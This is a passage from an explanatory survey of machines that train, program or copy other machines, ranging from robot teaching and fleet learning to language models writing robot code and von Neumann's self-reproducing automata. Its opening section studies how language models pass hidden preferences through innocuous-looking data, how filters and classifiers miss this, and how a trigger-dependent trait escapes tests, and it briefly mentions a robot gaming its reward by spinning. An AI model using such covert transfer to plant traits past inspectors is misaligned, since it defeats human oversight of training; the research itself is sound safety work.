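An inspector could have checked every message Bashful sent, because people had defined what each one meant and the inspector could work out its exact effect on Happy from the learning rule. Nobody can tell from reading a language model's number lists how they will affect the student, even though the lists look just as harmless as Bashful's messages.

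Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a primed teacher's lists from the control's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful detector might do better, since the lists must differ somehow if they change the student. The team also expected that limiting the teacher to single digits would pass on less of the preference than allowing three-digit numbers, but it passed on more.

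Ordinary text can also carry a hidden preference that a reader doesn't notice. In experiments on a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and another model, told what the preference is, removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Feng and colleagues report that students still pick up the preference, although later checks often found faint traces of it in the text.

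The teacher need not write anything at all. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, it only chooses from an existing collection of paired answers, where one answer in each pair carries a mark as the better one. Each pair gets a score:

*w* = [log π(*r*<sup>+</sup> | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*<sup>−</sup> | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*<sup>+</sup> | *p*) − log π(*r*<sup>−</sup> | *p*)]

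Here π is the probability that the teacher gives an answer, *p* is the question, *s* is the instruction that sets the preference, and *r*<sup>+</sup> and *r*<sup>−</sup> are the better and worse answers. If the teacher finds both answers equally likely without the instruction, and the better one three times as likely as the worse one with it, the pair's score *w* is log 3, or about 1.1. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can pass the preference on. Asking only who wrote the data would miss the teacher's influence, even if the answer were truthful, so the first of the three questions must also cover who selected the data.

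Anyone checking training data therefore also needs to check where it came from. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that the traits a student model picks up depend on both the model that generates its training data and the prompts people give that model. A useful record would name the generating model, include its prompts and note whether it shares a starting point with the student.

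An inspector can also test the student after training and compare it with a control, but the choice of tests matters. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but put the hidden animal into ordinary stories. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's usual opening instruction in place. In the most favourable setting, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present. Without it, the figure was 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training, so a tester who left the instruction out would have found almost nothing wrong.

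## Robots that share what they have learned

The Reading robots were alike and worked on the same small problem. Later projects tried harder cases. Engineers had robots send each other words, single parameters, maps and instructions, and eventually pooled the experience of many robots to train one network for all of them. In some projects the receiving robot's program determined what to accept, while in others people chose for the whole group.

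### Teaching by following

In the 1990s, Aude Billard and Gillian Hayes at the University of Edinburgh had one Lego robot teach another a small vocabulary by radio. *DRAMA, a Connectionist Architecture for Control and Learning in Autonomous Robots* (Billard and Hayes, 1999) describes each "word" as a byte with one of its eight bits switched on. At first the words had no connection to anything the learner sensed. Both robots carried a lamp and light sensors and followed each other around, so the learner soon reached the place where the teacher had just been and sensed much the same things there. For each link between a word and a sensor reading, the learner's neural network stored how often the two had occurred close together and the usual delay between them.

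In one experiment the robots drove through three corridors set at right angles, with an aluminium plate on the floor of the middle one. The teacher sent one word for south, one for north and one for the plate. In all five runs, each with ten trips through the corridors and about 176 teachings, the learner picked up all three words. About a fifth of the radio messages never arrived, and the two robots didn't always sense the same thing, so the network also formed some wrong links. On average, the right links were about twice as strong as the strongest wrong ones.

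People had fixed the teacher's vocabulary in advance, and the teacher never checked whether the learner had understood. It only chose which word to send and when, so this is a weaker example of one machine programming another than Bashful and Happy. But the method works better when the robots differ, because the learner links a word for "north" to whatever its own compass reads. In a second experiment, a person holding a lamp replaced the teacher robot, and the learner still learned.

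A robot cannot learn an agreed vocabulary alone, so these trials could not show how much time teaching saves. Billard and Dautenhahn (1999), in *Experiments in Learning by Imitation*, tested this question in simulation. Nine robots that already knew 31 words searched for nine coloured patches, and a robot that found a patch could send three words giving the patch's colour, distance and direction. The group learned the locations fastest when the finder told everyone at once, more slowly when robots exchanged locations only when they met, and slowest when each robot searched alone.

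### Evolution spread over a group

People had assigned Billard's teacher its role. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, instead based the role on performance. They put eight robots, each 12 centimetres across and built into a plastic food container, in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Metal strips in the floor supplied power, so the robots could run for hours. Each robot had to reach the lamp, after which a built-in routine drove it back to a random place at the edge.

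The controller had four weights, *a* to *d*, each a whole number from −8 to 7:

left motor = *a* + *b* × *s*

right motor = *c* + *d* × *s*

Here *s* is 1 if the left light sensor detects more light than the right one, and 0 otherwise. With *a* = 7, *b* = −4, *c* = 3 and *d* = 4, the robot curves right when the light is on its right and left when it is on its left. There are 16<sup>4</sup>, or 65,536, possible controllers, which is about the number of policies available to the Reading robots. All the weights started at zero, so at first no robot moved.

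Each robot kept a score between 10 and 255. Reaching the lamp added 127 points, and each broadcast subtracted one. From time to time a robot picked one of its weights at random, left it unchanged or changed it by one, and broadcast it by infrared to any robot within about 4 centimetres. Robots with higher scores broadcast more often and accepted weights from other robots less often.

The rule strongly favors the spread of weights from better robots to worse ones. A robot with a score of 200 broadcasts at about 78% of its opportunities and accepts about 22% of the weights it receives. For a robot with a score of 20, the figures are 8% and 92%. When the two are in range, a weight therefore has about a 72% chance of passing from the better robot to the worse one at each opportunity, and under a 2% chance of passing the other way. Neither robot needs the other's score, and no central computer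 compares them.

The receiver could therefore refuse a weight, though it decided by a biased coin toss and not by examining the weight. Watson and coauthors mention a simulation by their colleague Miguel Schneider-Fontán, which suggested that good controllers would not last in the group if robots could not resist each other's broadcasts.

Within the first 20 minutes, the robots as a group were reaching the lamp four times a minute. Over runs of 140 minutes, they overtook a controller that the researchers had tuned by hand. Watson and colleagues put the probability that evolution outperformed the hand design at 0.935. With six runs of each, that is good evidence that evolution matched the human design and weaker evidence that it beat it. Many groups settled on an unplanned way of driving, in which the robot always turned in the same direction and changed only how tightly it turned. This looks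 less direct than the hand-designed method, but it let the motors run faster.

The experiment had no group that evolved without exchanging weights, so it does not show how much the exchange contributed. Watson and colleagues base their case for speed on a calculation. In their example, one robot would need five years to test all the controllers, and 100 robots would need 18 days.

Two details of the design matter for control. A robot kept its old score when it accepted a new weight, so just after picking up a bad weight, it still broadcast at the rate set by its previous controller's score. The researchers could count visits to the lamp, but their hardware did not let them see which weights the robots sent each other.

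In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) class this as a limited form of self-replication. Only the weights were copied, and the number of robots stayed at eight. In *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017) review the later research, which extended the method to the collective behaviour of robot swarms.

### A shared store of knowledge

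Robots in the pen had to meet before they could exchange anything. RoboEarth, a research project that ran until 2014, gave robots an online database that they could read from and add to at any time. Markus Waibel, one of its researchers, called the idea a "Wikipedia for robots" in Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013).

*A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) describes three kinds of content that robots can share: models of objects, maps of places, and "action recipes", which break a task into steps. A recipe for serving a drink includes moving to the bottle, grasping it and handing it over. The recipe specifies which skills to use and in what order, but it contains no motor commands, so each robot needs its own software for basic skills such as moving to a place or closing its gripper.

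The first test used football robots from Stuttgart and Eindhoven, with different wheels and different software. They took turns finding a way through a maze of 48 squares, each a metre wide, by moving forward, back, left or right. The robots shared a table with one number for each move from each square, 192 in all. For example, if reaching the target earns 100 points and each move loses 1, the move that enters the target is worth 99, the best move from the square before it is worth 98, and so on back to the start. A robot that always picks the move with the highest number therefore takes the shortest path. The first robot wandered at random and uploaded its table when it reached the target. Each later robot downloaded the table, used it and uploaded an improved version, until every robot could take the shortest path.

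In another test, a robot that had never seen a mock hospital room received a written command to serve a drink. It downloaded the recipe for the task, a map, the last known positions of the furniture and a model of the bottle that included where to grip it, then delivered the drink. In a third test, an arm with accurate sensors worked out how a cupboard door swings by pulling it and measuring how far its hand strayed from the expected path. A second robot with poorer sensors downloaded the position of the hinge and the radius of the door, and opened the door without having to work out how it swings.

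In RoboEarth, a robot requests content when it needs it, and a program on the server can check whether the robot has the skills and sensors that a recipe requires. This check only tests compatibility, so it would not catch a wrong hinge position. The server could also generate new recipes by combining uploads from different robots. Waibel and colleagues expected a worldwide network of this kind to create new legal, privacy and safety risks, but at the time they considered these small compared with the technical obstacles.

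One aim of the project was to prove that such a database "greatly speeds up" robot learning, according to CORDIS's *A new world wide web strictly for robots*, an interview with Waibel on the European Union's research site. The three tests show that robots could use each other's knowledge, and in the cupboard test a robot used it to do something that its own sensors made difficult. But none of the tests timed the same robot with and without the database, so they don't measure the speed-up. Kelly and Keating's small comparisons at Reading are better evidence on that point.

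### One model for many robots

Fleet learning replaces the shared database with a shared neural network. Many robots send their experience to a central computer, which trains one model on all of it, and every robot then receives the new weights. The engineers who run the system decide when to install the weights, and the robots cannot reject them.

Google built an early version for grasping objects and published the results in 2016. Over about two months, 6 to 14 robot arms at a time made some 800,000 attempts to grasp objects in bins. From these attempts, a neural network learned to predict from a camera image whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp. A single arm working at the same pace would have needed about 12 to 28 months to make as many attempts. The trained system failed in about 18% of attempts, compared with 34% for a version that used one camera image and then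 moved without correcting itself. This comparison shows the benefit of watching the hand as it moves but doesn't measure the benefit of pooling data.

A separate Google experiment that year tested sharing more directly. Four robots practised opening doors and trained a common controller, which learned faster and handled variation better than one trained on a single robot.

### Why a skill may not fit another body

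Google's arms were nearly alike. When robots differ, copying joint angles from one to another can fail, as the two-link arm from the first section shows. Suppose a robot with 30-centimetre links has learned to pick up a cup with its shoulder joint at 0 degrees and its elbow at 90. Those angles put its hand 30 centimetres forward and 30 to the side. A robot with 40-centimetre links that copies them puts its hand 40 centimetres forward and 40 to the side, and misses the cup by 14 centimetres.

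Sending the position of the cup instead of the joint angles solves this, because each robot can calculate its own angles. But an arm with two 20-centimetre links still can't reach the cup, which is 42 centimetres from the shoulder. Differences in grippers and cameras are harder to account for. A suction gripper can't use a grip meant for fingers, and a network trained on pictures from a wrist camera may fail with pictures from a ceiling camera.

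One remedy is to send something more general than motor commands, such as Billard's words or RoboEarth's recipes. In 2015, researchers at Cornell and Brown passed what one robot had learned to another of a different design, though a demonstration alone doesn't show how much practice this saves. *X-Sim* (2025) describes a way for a robot to learn from a person instead of another robot. The method extracts an object's movement from a video of a person handling it, then trains a robot in simulation to move the object the same way.

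Another remedy is to train one network on data from many bodies so that it learns what they have in common. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project, a collaboration of 21 institutions including Google DeepMind, released over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. On robots with little data of their own, a model trained on data from the collection succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods those robots' laboratories had developed. On robots with plenty of data, the shared model did no better than models trained on each robot's data alone, probably because it was too small to absorb so much variety.

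The most informative test used a larger model and asked one of Google's robots to perform skills that appeared only in recordings from a different robot. The success rate was 27% when the model was trained on data from Google's own robot and 76% when it was trained on the pooled data. When the researchers removed the other robot's recordings from the pool, the success rate fell to 43%. About two thirds of the gain came from those recordings, which is much stronger evidence of transfer than a good score alone.

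Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, reported a similar comparison in 2025 for π0.5, a model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms it has not seen before. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing household work. Performance dropped when the company left out the data from other kinds of robot. In the same year Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics 1.5, which uses one set of weights to control a pair of table-mounted arms, a second pair of a different make and a humanoid. The company announced that selected tasks it had taught to only one of these robots also worked on the others, but this doesn't mean that every skill will transfer.

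### When one robot learns, do they all?

Companies often make stronger claims about fleet learning. When Tesla introduced its Autopilot driving software in October 2015, Elon Musk told reporters that when one car learns something, they all learn it. The claim is true as far as copying goes, since a thousand identical machines can download the same weights.

The claim that one robot's learning improves the whole fleet is misleading. In most fleets, a single robot only records what happened. Someone then has to select the recording, retrain the model, check that it hasn't become worse at other tasks, and release it. One robot's hundred failures with a glass bottle would make up about 0.01% of a training set the size of Google's, and the new model might handle glass no better than the old one. A company could test the claim by letting one robot practise a new task, updating the fleet, and reporting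 how much the other robots improved compared with robots that did not get the update.

### One fault in every robot

Robots that share what they have learned also spread their mistakes. Before their nine simulated robots searched for patches, Billard and Dautenhahn tested how a vocabulary spreads from one teacher to eight learners. A learner began to teach others once it had linked a word to the same sensation a set number of times. About a fifth of all links were wrong, because teacher and learner had sensed different things. When that number was below 50, learners started teaching too early, their errors spread quickly, and wrong meanings outnumbered right ones. At 50, learners gathered enough evidence before teaching, and the vocabulary spread correctly.

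Robots that run one shared model all get its faults at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 robots learn separately, and each has a 1% chance of learning to mistake a glass door for an opening. About ten of them will have the fault. If all 1,000 instead run one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of them has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten faulty robots in both cases. But the whole fleet is practically certain not to fail if the robots learn separately, and another robot can usually take over from one that fails. If a shared model has the fault, a second robot doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake in the same place.

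Shared software has already caused this problem on public roads, though learning may not have produced the fault. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. The following month Cruise recalled 950 cars, because any of them could have responded in the same way, and fixed them with a software update. Watson and colleagues' robots had no central copy to correct, so removing a bad weight would have meant resetting all eight robots at once, before any of them could broadcast it again.

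## AI models that write programs for robots

A language model can change a robot by writing code for it, as a human programmer would. The code can give the robot a new sequence of actions, a new rule for choosing between them, or a new reward to learn from. Bashful could change much less in Happy by sending it reports about walls.

### Write, run and repair

The model first needs a list of the commands the robot accepts. Suppose a wheeled robot with a camera and a gripper accepts five commands. *Find* gives the direction and distance of an object in view, *turn* and *drive* move the robot, and *grip* and *release* work the gripper. A person asks for the red ball.

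The model writes a program that finds the ball, turns towards it, drives the full distance, grips the ball and drives back. But the ball is behind the robot, so *find* returns nothing, and the program stops with an error because it has no direction to turn to. The software around the model adds the error message to the model's input. The model then rewrites the program so that the robot turns 30 degrees at a time until the ball comes into view.

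The new version runs without an error, but the robot drives the full 2 metres, knocks the ball away, closes its gripper on nothing and returns without the ball. Because this failure produces no error message, the software has to return other evidence, such as a picture taken after each command or a reading of how far the gripper closed. With that evidence, the model can write a version that stops 20 centimetres short, measures again and moves forward slowly, so that the robot brings back the ball.

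The model's weights stay the same, and only the program changes. The model still counts as the program's producer, because the final program depends on failed runs that no person described to the model. The change also lasts, since the saved program keeps working after the model is disconnected.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that work this way. One of them, ASPIRE, records each command with pictures from before and after it, reruns repaired programs, and keeps a library of fixes that worked. Adding the recording and the library together raised its average success rate on a set of simulated handling tasks from 14% to 62%. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

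### Programs written in one pass

The early systems had no repair step. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues gave a language model the names of a robot's commands, a few instructions with matching code, and then a new instruction to write code for. The model filled in some details that people leave vague. In one case, the sample code moved a bowl 30 centimetres to the left, and the model chose 10 centimetres when told to move a block "a bit to the right". If a program called a function that did not exist, the software had the model write that function.

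The Google team tested the programs on a simulated table with blocks and bowls, running 50 trials per task. The programs succeeded 97% of the time on familiar multi-step instructions. On unfamiliar instructions with unfamiliar details, they succeeded 80% of the time, or 62% if the task needed exact geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. A neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations succeeded 79% of the time on the familiar multi-step tasks but never on the unfamiliar ones. The team also demonstrated the method on real arms and on a mobile robot in a kitchen, but did not count successes there.

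The programs could only combine commands that people had already written. *SimEX* (2026), from a group at Amazon, likewise says that the performance of one-pass methods in general often depends on carefully designed functions for seeing, planning and gripping. Liang and colleagues' software rejected some programs, such as any that tried to import other code, but it checked only the program's text and could not predict whether the arm would hit something.

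### Writing the reward

Some skills, such as spinning a pen in the fingers, are too hard to write as a list of steps, so engineers use reinforcement learning and write a reward instead. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the reward. GPT-4 received the simulator's code and a description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The software trained a controller on each candidate that ran, and scored the controllers using a measure of success that people had supplied. It then returned the best reward to GPT-4, with figures showing how the value of each term changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Five rounds from each of five fresh starts produced 400 candidates for each task.

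One reward for turning an object in a robot hand combined three terms:

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × speed penalty

The rotation term measures how well the object matches the target angle, the distance term depends on the gap between the fingertips and the object, and the penalty applies to fast spinning. Separate figures for each term help the model choose which one to change. When the researchers gave the model only the overall score, average performance on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

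Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, or 24 tasks, though their detailed results show that this count includes some ties. The result is still strong, because the experts were the researchers who designed the tasks, and the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

*DrEureka* (2024) extended the method to real robots. The model also chose how much the simulator should vary conditions such as friction, so that the controller would not depend on one exact simulation. On real ground, four-legged robots trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than robots trained with human-designed rewards and settings. One robot stayed balanced on a yoga ball for minutes.

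A reward has wider effects than a single program. A program for fetching a ball specifies one way to fetch it, and a programmer can read it and see that the robot will drive 2 metres. A reward, like any goal, shapes all the learning that follows, and it can be used to train any number of controllers. Its effects are also harder to predict. The wheeled robot in the first section earned a point every second by spinning on the spot, although its reward for avoiding bumps didn't mention spinning.

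Reading a reward is a weak way to check how good a controller it will produce. In a few cases, Eureka's rewards tended to go up where the experts' went down, yet they produced much better controllers. People still supplied the final measure of success, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not match what people want. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, they replaced the measure with a person's written comments on each attempt. The resulting robot ran a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred its gait.

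### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model could help people program an unfamiliar robot. Eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience tried to get four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Four of them, chosen at random, formed a team that could use Anthropic's model Claude, and the other four formed a team without it. Both teams first drove the robots with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robots, read the camera and the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to steer the robot. Finally, they had to get the robot to find and fetch the ball on its own.

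The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed incorrect advice online and gave up on the easiest method. But the team without Claude finished its steering program sooner and worked out how to track the robot's position more quickly. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

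The Claude team also sent its robot forward at one metre per second for five seconds, even though the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off. Later, the team trained its program to recognize a green ball, but the robot had trouble finding it on green artificial grass.

Each team had only four people and one day, so a difference of one task could easily come from who was on which team. The gap in time is more convincing, though the organizers probably narrowed it by giving the team without Claude a hint about connecting. The gap may also have been wider than it would be for people who had never relied on Claude, because all the participants used it every day at work and losing it may have slowed them more.

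In a follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming work to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. The model available in 2025 had failed to do the tasks alone and got stuck on the connection. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

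Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball but could not control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch it, so the hardware was capable of the task. None of the tasks involved low-level control, such as working out how to move the legs. A person also plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. Anthropic designed, ran and scored both tests of its own product, so independent replication would be useful.

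### Agents that run robot experiments

Besides writing programs, robotics researchers change how a controller trains, test it on a robot, study the failures and try something else. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this work to coding agents. They used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and an agent. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

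The paper reports a 99% success rate for runs in which a robot could retry up to eight times, not for single attempts. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% within eight. The real tries were not independent, because the robot could respond to what had gone wrong, which is a useful skill. On the T-shaped block, all three agents the team compared wrote rules that worked in simulation, but two of the three failed on the real robot.

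The work went faster with more robots: one agent took about five hours to solve the block task, and eight agents took two. The agents shared code through Git, a system that programmers use to track and combine changes. Each agent could choose which of the others' changes to adopt, whereas in fleet learning engineers install the same weights on every robot. One agent's code could therefore help train the controller of a robot that agent had never operated. Xiao and colleagues call this borrowing spontaneous, although their prompt told every agent to watch the others' work and use what it learned.

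People did much of their work before the agents started. They recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, specified how accurate and fast the success detector had to be, and gave feedback on the routines that checked each result and reset the scene. They also built the stations and limited how far the arms could move and how hard the grippers could squeeze. The agents then ran commands without asking for approval, so these limits served part of the role of the researcher at the laptop in Project Fetch.

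Resetting adds work to physical trials because a person or machine has to put the ball back after every attempt. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a project on improving robot programs through physical trials and human guidance, also treats automatic checking and resetting as a substantial part of the system. Resetting a simulation takes almost no effort. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran simulated experiments on four-legged walking and also had to deal with faults in starting the simulator. It covers one agent on one project, so it is limited evidence of how often such work succeeds.

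### A test across 47 robots

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader test. Most of the team work at universities, not at the companies whose agents they compared. They built 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots and tried eight agents on 456 of the harder ones. Each agent could send commands directly, write a program or train a controller. In the setting closest to a real robot, the agent had only the robot's sensors and usually could not reset the scene. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of the tasks.

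On the 391 tasks that also had an easier setting, the same agent solved 30% under the robot-like conditions and 77% with full access to the simulator and unlimited resets. The researchers then added these advantages separately in a new set of runs:

| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
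| All of these | 68% |

Being able to start again helped this agent more than knowing exactly where everything was. A robot in a kitchen can't restore a glass it has broken, so success in a simulator that allows resets is a poor guide to what an agent could do in a real kitchen.

The robot-like setting raised failure rates most for precise work. Across the eight agents, the failure rate rose from 34% in the easier setting to 80% in the robot-like one for assembling parts, but only from 23% to 35% for placing objects. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks when the simulation paused during its reasoning, and 17 of the same 54 when the simulation kept running.

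Training a controller sometimes worked where hand-written code did not. In football matches between humanoid robots, agents with a graphics processor and training software trained a controller in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches. Agents without these tools wrote the walking movements by hand and won none of 20. The two setups differed in several ways, including whether the instructions contained an example of training, so the processor alone may not explain the result.

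The 34% probably understates what the agent can do across all 1,156 tasks, because the team removed easy tasks and most of those that a smaller model had already solved. But every result comes from simulation, and real robots add wear, slipping and unreliable sensors. Each agent attempted each test only once, so small differences between agents may be due to luck.

### Deciding whether a program worked

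To improve a program, an agent needs accurate feedback on whether the last version worked. Li and colleagues tested 13 detectors that use AI models to judge whether a robot has completed a handling task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of the shares of successes and failures it recognized. About a quarter of the failed runs in a separate analysis involved an instruction that omitted a requirement or conflicted with the test.

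Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 10 work, and a detector correctly judges 77% of the working programs and 77% of the faulty ones. It accepts about 8 working programs and 21 faulty ones. If the agent stores every accepted program for other agents to reuse, most of the programs in the library will be faulty. A second, equally accurate check with independent errors would still leave about 6 working programs and 5 faulty ones.

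## Machines that build copies of themselves

To copy itself, a machine has to obtain parts, join them correctly and give the copy whatever it needs to make another. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine might do this. His colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed his unfinished texts, which were published after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

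Von Neumann started from the puzzle of how living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, more complicated descendants. Machine tools make things simpler than themselves. This seems unavoidable, because a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it as well as rules for the assembly, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

### Constructor, copier, controller and description

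Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds of part, such as girders, a "muscle" that contracts, elements that weld or cut, and elements that pass signals. The machine has three working units and a description:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of a machine and builds that machine from loose parts. Because it can build any machine whose description it is given, it is a universal constructor.
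- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on in turn, ties their products together and cuts them loose.
- The description, φ, is a chain of girders. A side piece at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0.

To make a machine X, the controller has the copier duplicate φ(X), has the constructor build X from one copy, and attaches another copy to X. If X is A + B + C, the machine builds itself:

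(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two machines of the form (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The constructor uses up a description as it reads it. If the copier makes only two copies of the description, the constructor uses one, the offspring receives the other, and the parent has none left. Burks points out that with three copies, the parent can keep one and reproduce again.

The machine has to use the description twice to avoid an endless regress. If the description had to list everything in the offspring, it would also have to describe the description that the offspring carries. A 1,000-symbol description of the three units would need more symbols to describe those 1,000, then more to describe the added symbols, and so on. In von Neumann's design, φ describes only the three units. The copier first duplicates φ symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and the constructor then reads one of the copies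 as instructions.

Biologists later found the same double use in cells. Freitas and Merkle explain that ribosomes act as the constructor and the enzyme DNA polymerase copies the DNA without interpreting it, although cells are more complicated than the design.

### How an error passes to the next generation

Von Neumann also considered a machine with an extra unit, D, that does some other job. If D is a drill, the description covers A, B, C and the drill, and every offspring has a drill too. He then asked what happens if one element changes at random.

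| Where the change falls | What follows |
|---|---|
| Parent's constructor, copier or controller | The parent usually fails to reproduce itself properly |
| Description of those three units | The parent builds an offspring that is probably sterile |
| Description of D | The offspring has a changed D and passes the change on |

Suppose a changed symbol in a machine's description specifies a 6-millimetre drill instead of a 5-millimetre one. All later generations will have the larger drill, because each machine both builds from the altered description and copies it. If a parent's drill wears down, its offspring still gets a new one of the original size.

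A machine could instead inspect its own body and copy what it finds. Von Neumann thought this would be harder, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and the inspector has to keep track of which ones it has already listed. Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, nevertheless presented a theoretical machine that reproduces without starting with a description of itself. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) treats self-examination as a second solution to von Neumann's problem. Inheritance works differently in such a machine, because it can pass on changes it acquired while running, whether a worn drill or an improvement.

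### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complexity above which machines can build others at least as complex as themselves, rather than only simpler ones. He measured complexity crudely, by the number of parts, and guessed that the minimum was "in the millions". But he had no good estimate, and he warned that the figure depends on how one defines a part.

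Von Neumann's later design replaced the loose parts with a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. Taylor and Dorin (2020) report in *From Idea to Reality* that one machine with its description would have needed about 200,000 squares. The design first ran on a computer in 1995, in a somewhat simplified form. It leaves out fuel, and the machine has no way to repair itself.

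Barry McMullin, an artificial life researcher whom Freitas and Merkle quote, disputes the common view that the threshold is the minimum for self-replication and that a universal constructor is required. He considers universal construction absurdly excessive for a machine that only has to copy itself. A universal constructor also may not be able to build itself, because "universal" means only that it can build every machine in some chosen set, and that set may not include the constructor.

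Christopher Langton's self-replicating loop of 1984 supports McMullin's first point. It occupies 86 squares on a similar grid and has no universal constructor. McMullin's reading also fits von Neumann's text better than the usual one does, because von Neumann lists self-reproduction and the growth of complexity as separate questions. A universal constructor helps with the second because it can still build from a description after the description has changed, whereas the loop can build little besides another loop.

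### A formal version

Von Neumann never defined the threshold precisely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring it by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. Engineers at the University of Michigan had already tried another approach they called generation theory. Menezes and Kabamba (2006) claimed in *Information Requirements for Self-Reproducing Systems in Lunar Robotic Colonies* to be the first to calculate the threshold explicitly.

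The theory starts from a set of machines *M*, a set of resources *R* and a function *G*. If machine *m* works on resources *r*, the outcome is *G*(*m*, *r*), which may or may not be a machine. In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) give every machine a generation rank, which in effect counts how many generations can follow it. A machine that can build no other machine has rank 0, a machine whose highest-ranked offspring has rank 0 has rank 1, and so on.

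A machine of rank 3 can produce nothing better than rank 2, so its line dies out. But if only 50 kinds of machine exist, a line of 51 machines must contain the same kind twice, and that kind can repeat the sequence for as long as the resources last. Any machine that can start a line of 51 can therefore start an endless one. Kabamba and colleagues use this threshold in rank to derive a threshold in information. If 1,000 out of a million possible machines reach the required rank, picking one of them from the million takes log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000 / 1,000), or about 10 bits.

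Menezes and Kabamba conclude that a self-reproducing machine must be specifically designed, but the calculation supports only the weaker claim that a random assembly of parts is unlikely to work. The result also changes with the list of machines and resources, as von Neumann's did with the list of parts.

The most practical result comes from Kabamba and colleagues' simulation of a two-jointed arm that picks up and places the parts of another arm. Small errors in the arm's joints made it place the parts slightly wrong, so the next arm was less precise. If, for illustration, the error starts at 0.1 millimetres and grows by half each generation, the seventh arm is off by 1.1 millimetres, which is too much if the tolerance is 1 millimetre. If sensors and feedback removed half of the error after each increase, the error would instead shrink by a quarter per generation. The simulated line of arms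 continued only with such correction.

Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, notes that with a single resource, a machine *m* replicates itself exactly when *G*(*m*) = *m*. The formal definition therefore admits some strange cases, such as e<sup>*t*</sup> when the "machines" are mathematical functions and *G* takes the derivative.

In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) proposes a stricter test to separate an object that reproduces itself from one that its surroundings copy. The object must multiply and consist of a code and a machine. Its offspring must inherit changes to the code but not changes to the machine, the code must be enough to work out the machine, and removing the machine must stop the code from being copied. The test rules out a grid where every square next to a 1 becomes a 1. It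 is meant to include von Neumann's full design, but Doubrovinski shows this only under stated assumptions. Laing's self-inspecting machine would seem to fail, because its offspring inherit changes to its body.

### Copying, evolving and making

Taylor and Dorin divide replicators by what they can do besides copy themselves. A standard-replicator only copies itself. An evo-replicator can also pass on changes, so its descendants can evolve by natural selection. A maker-replicator can also make other things. Von Neumann's machine is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator, because its description can change and its constructor can build anything it has a description of.

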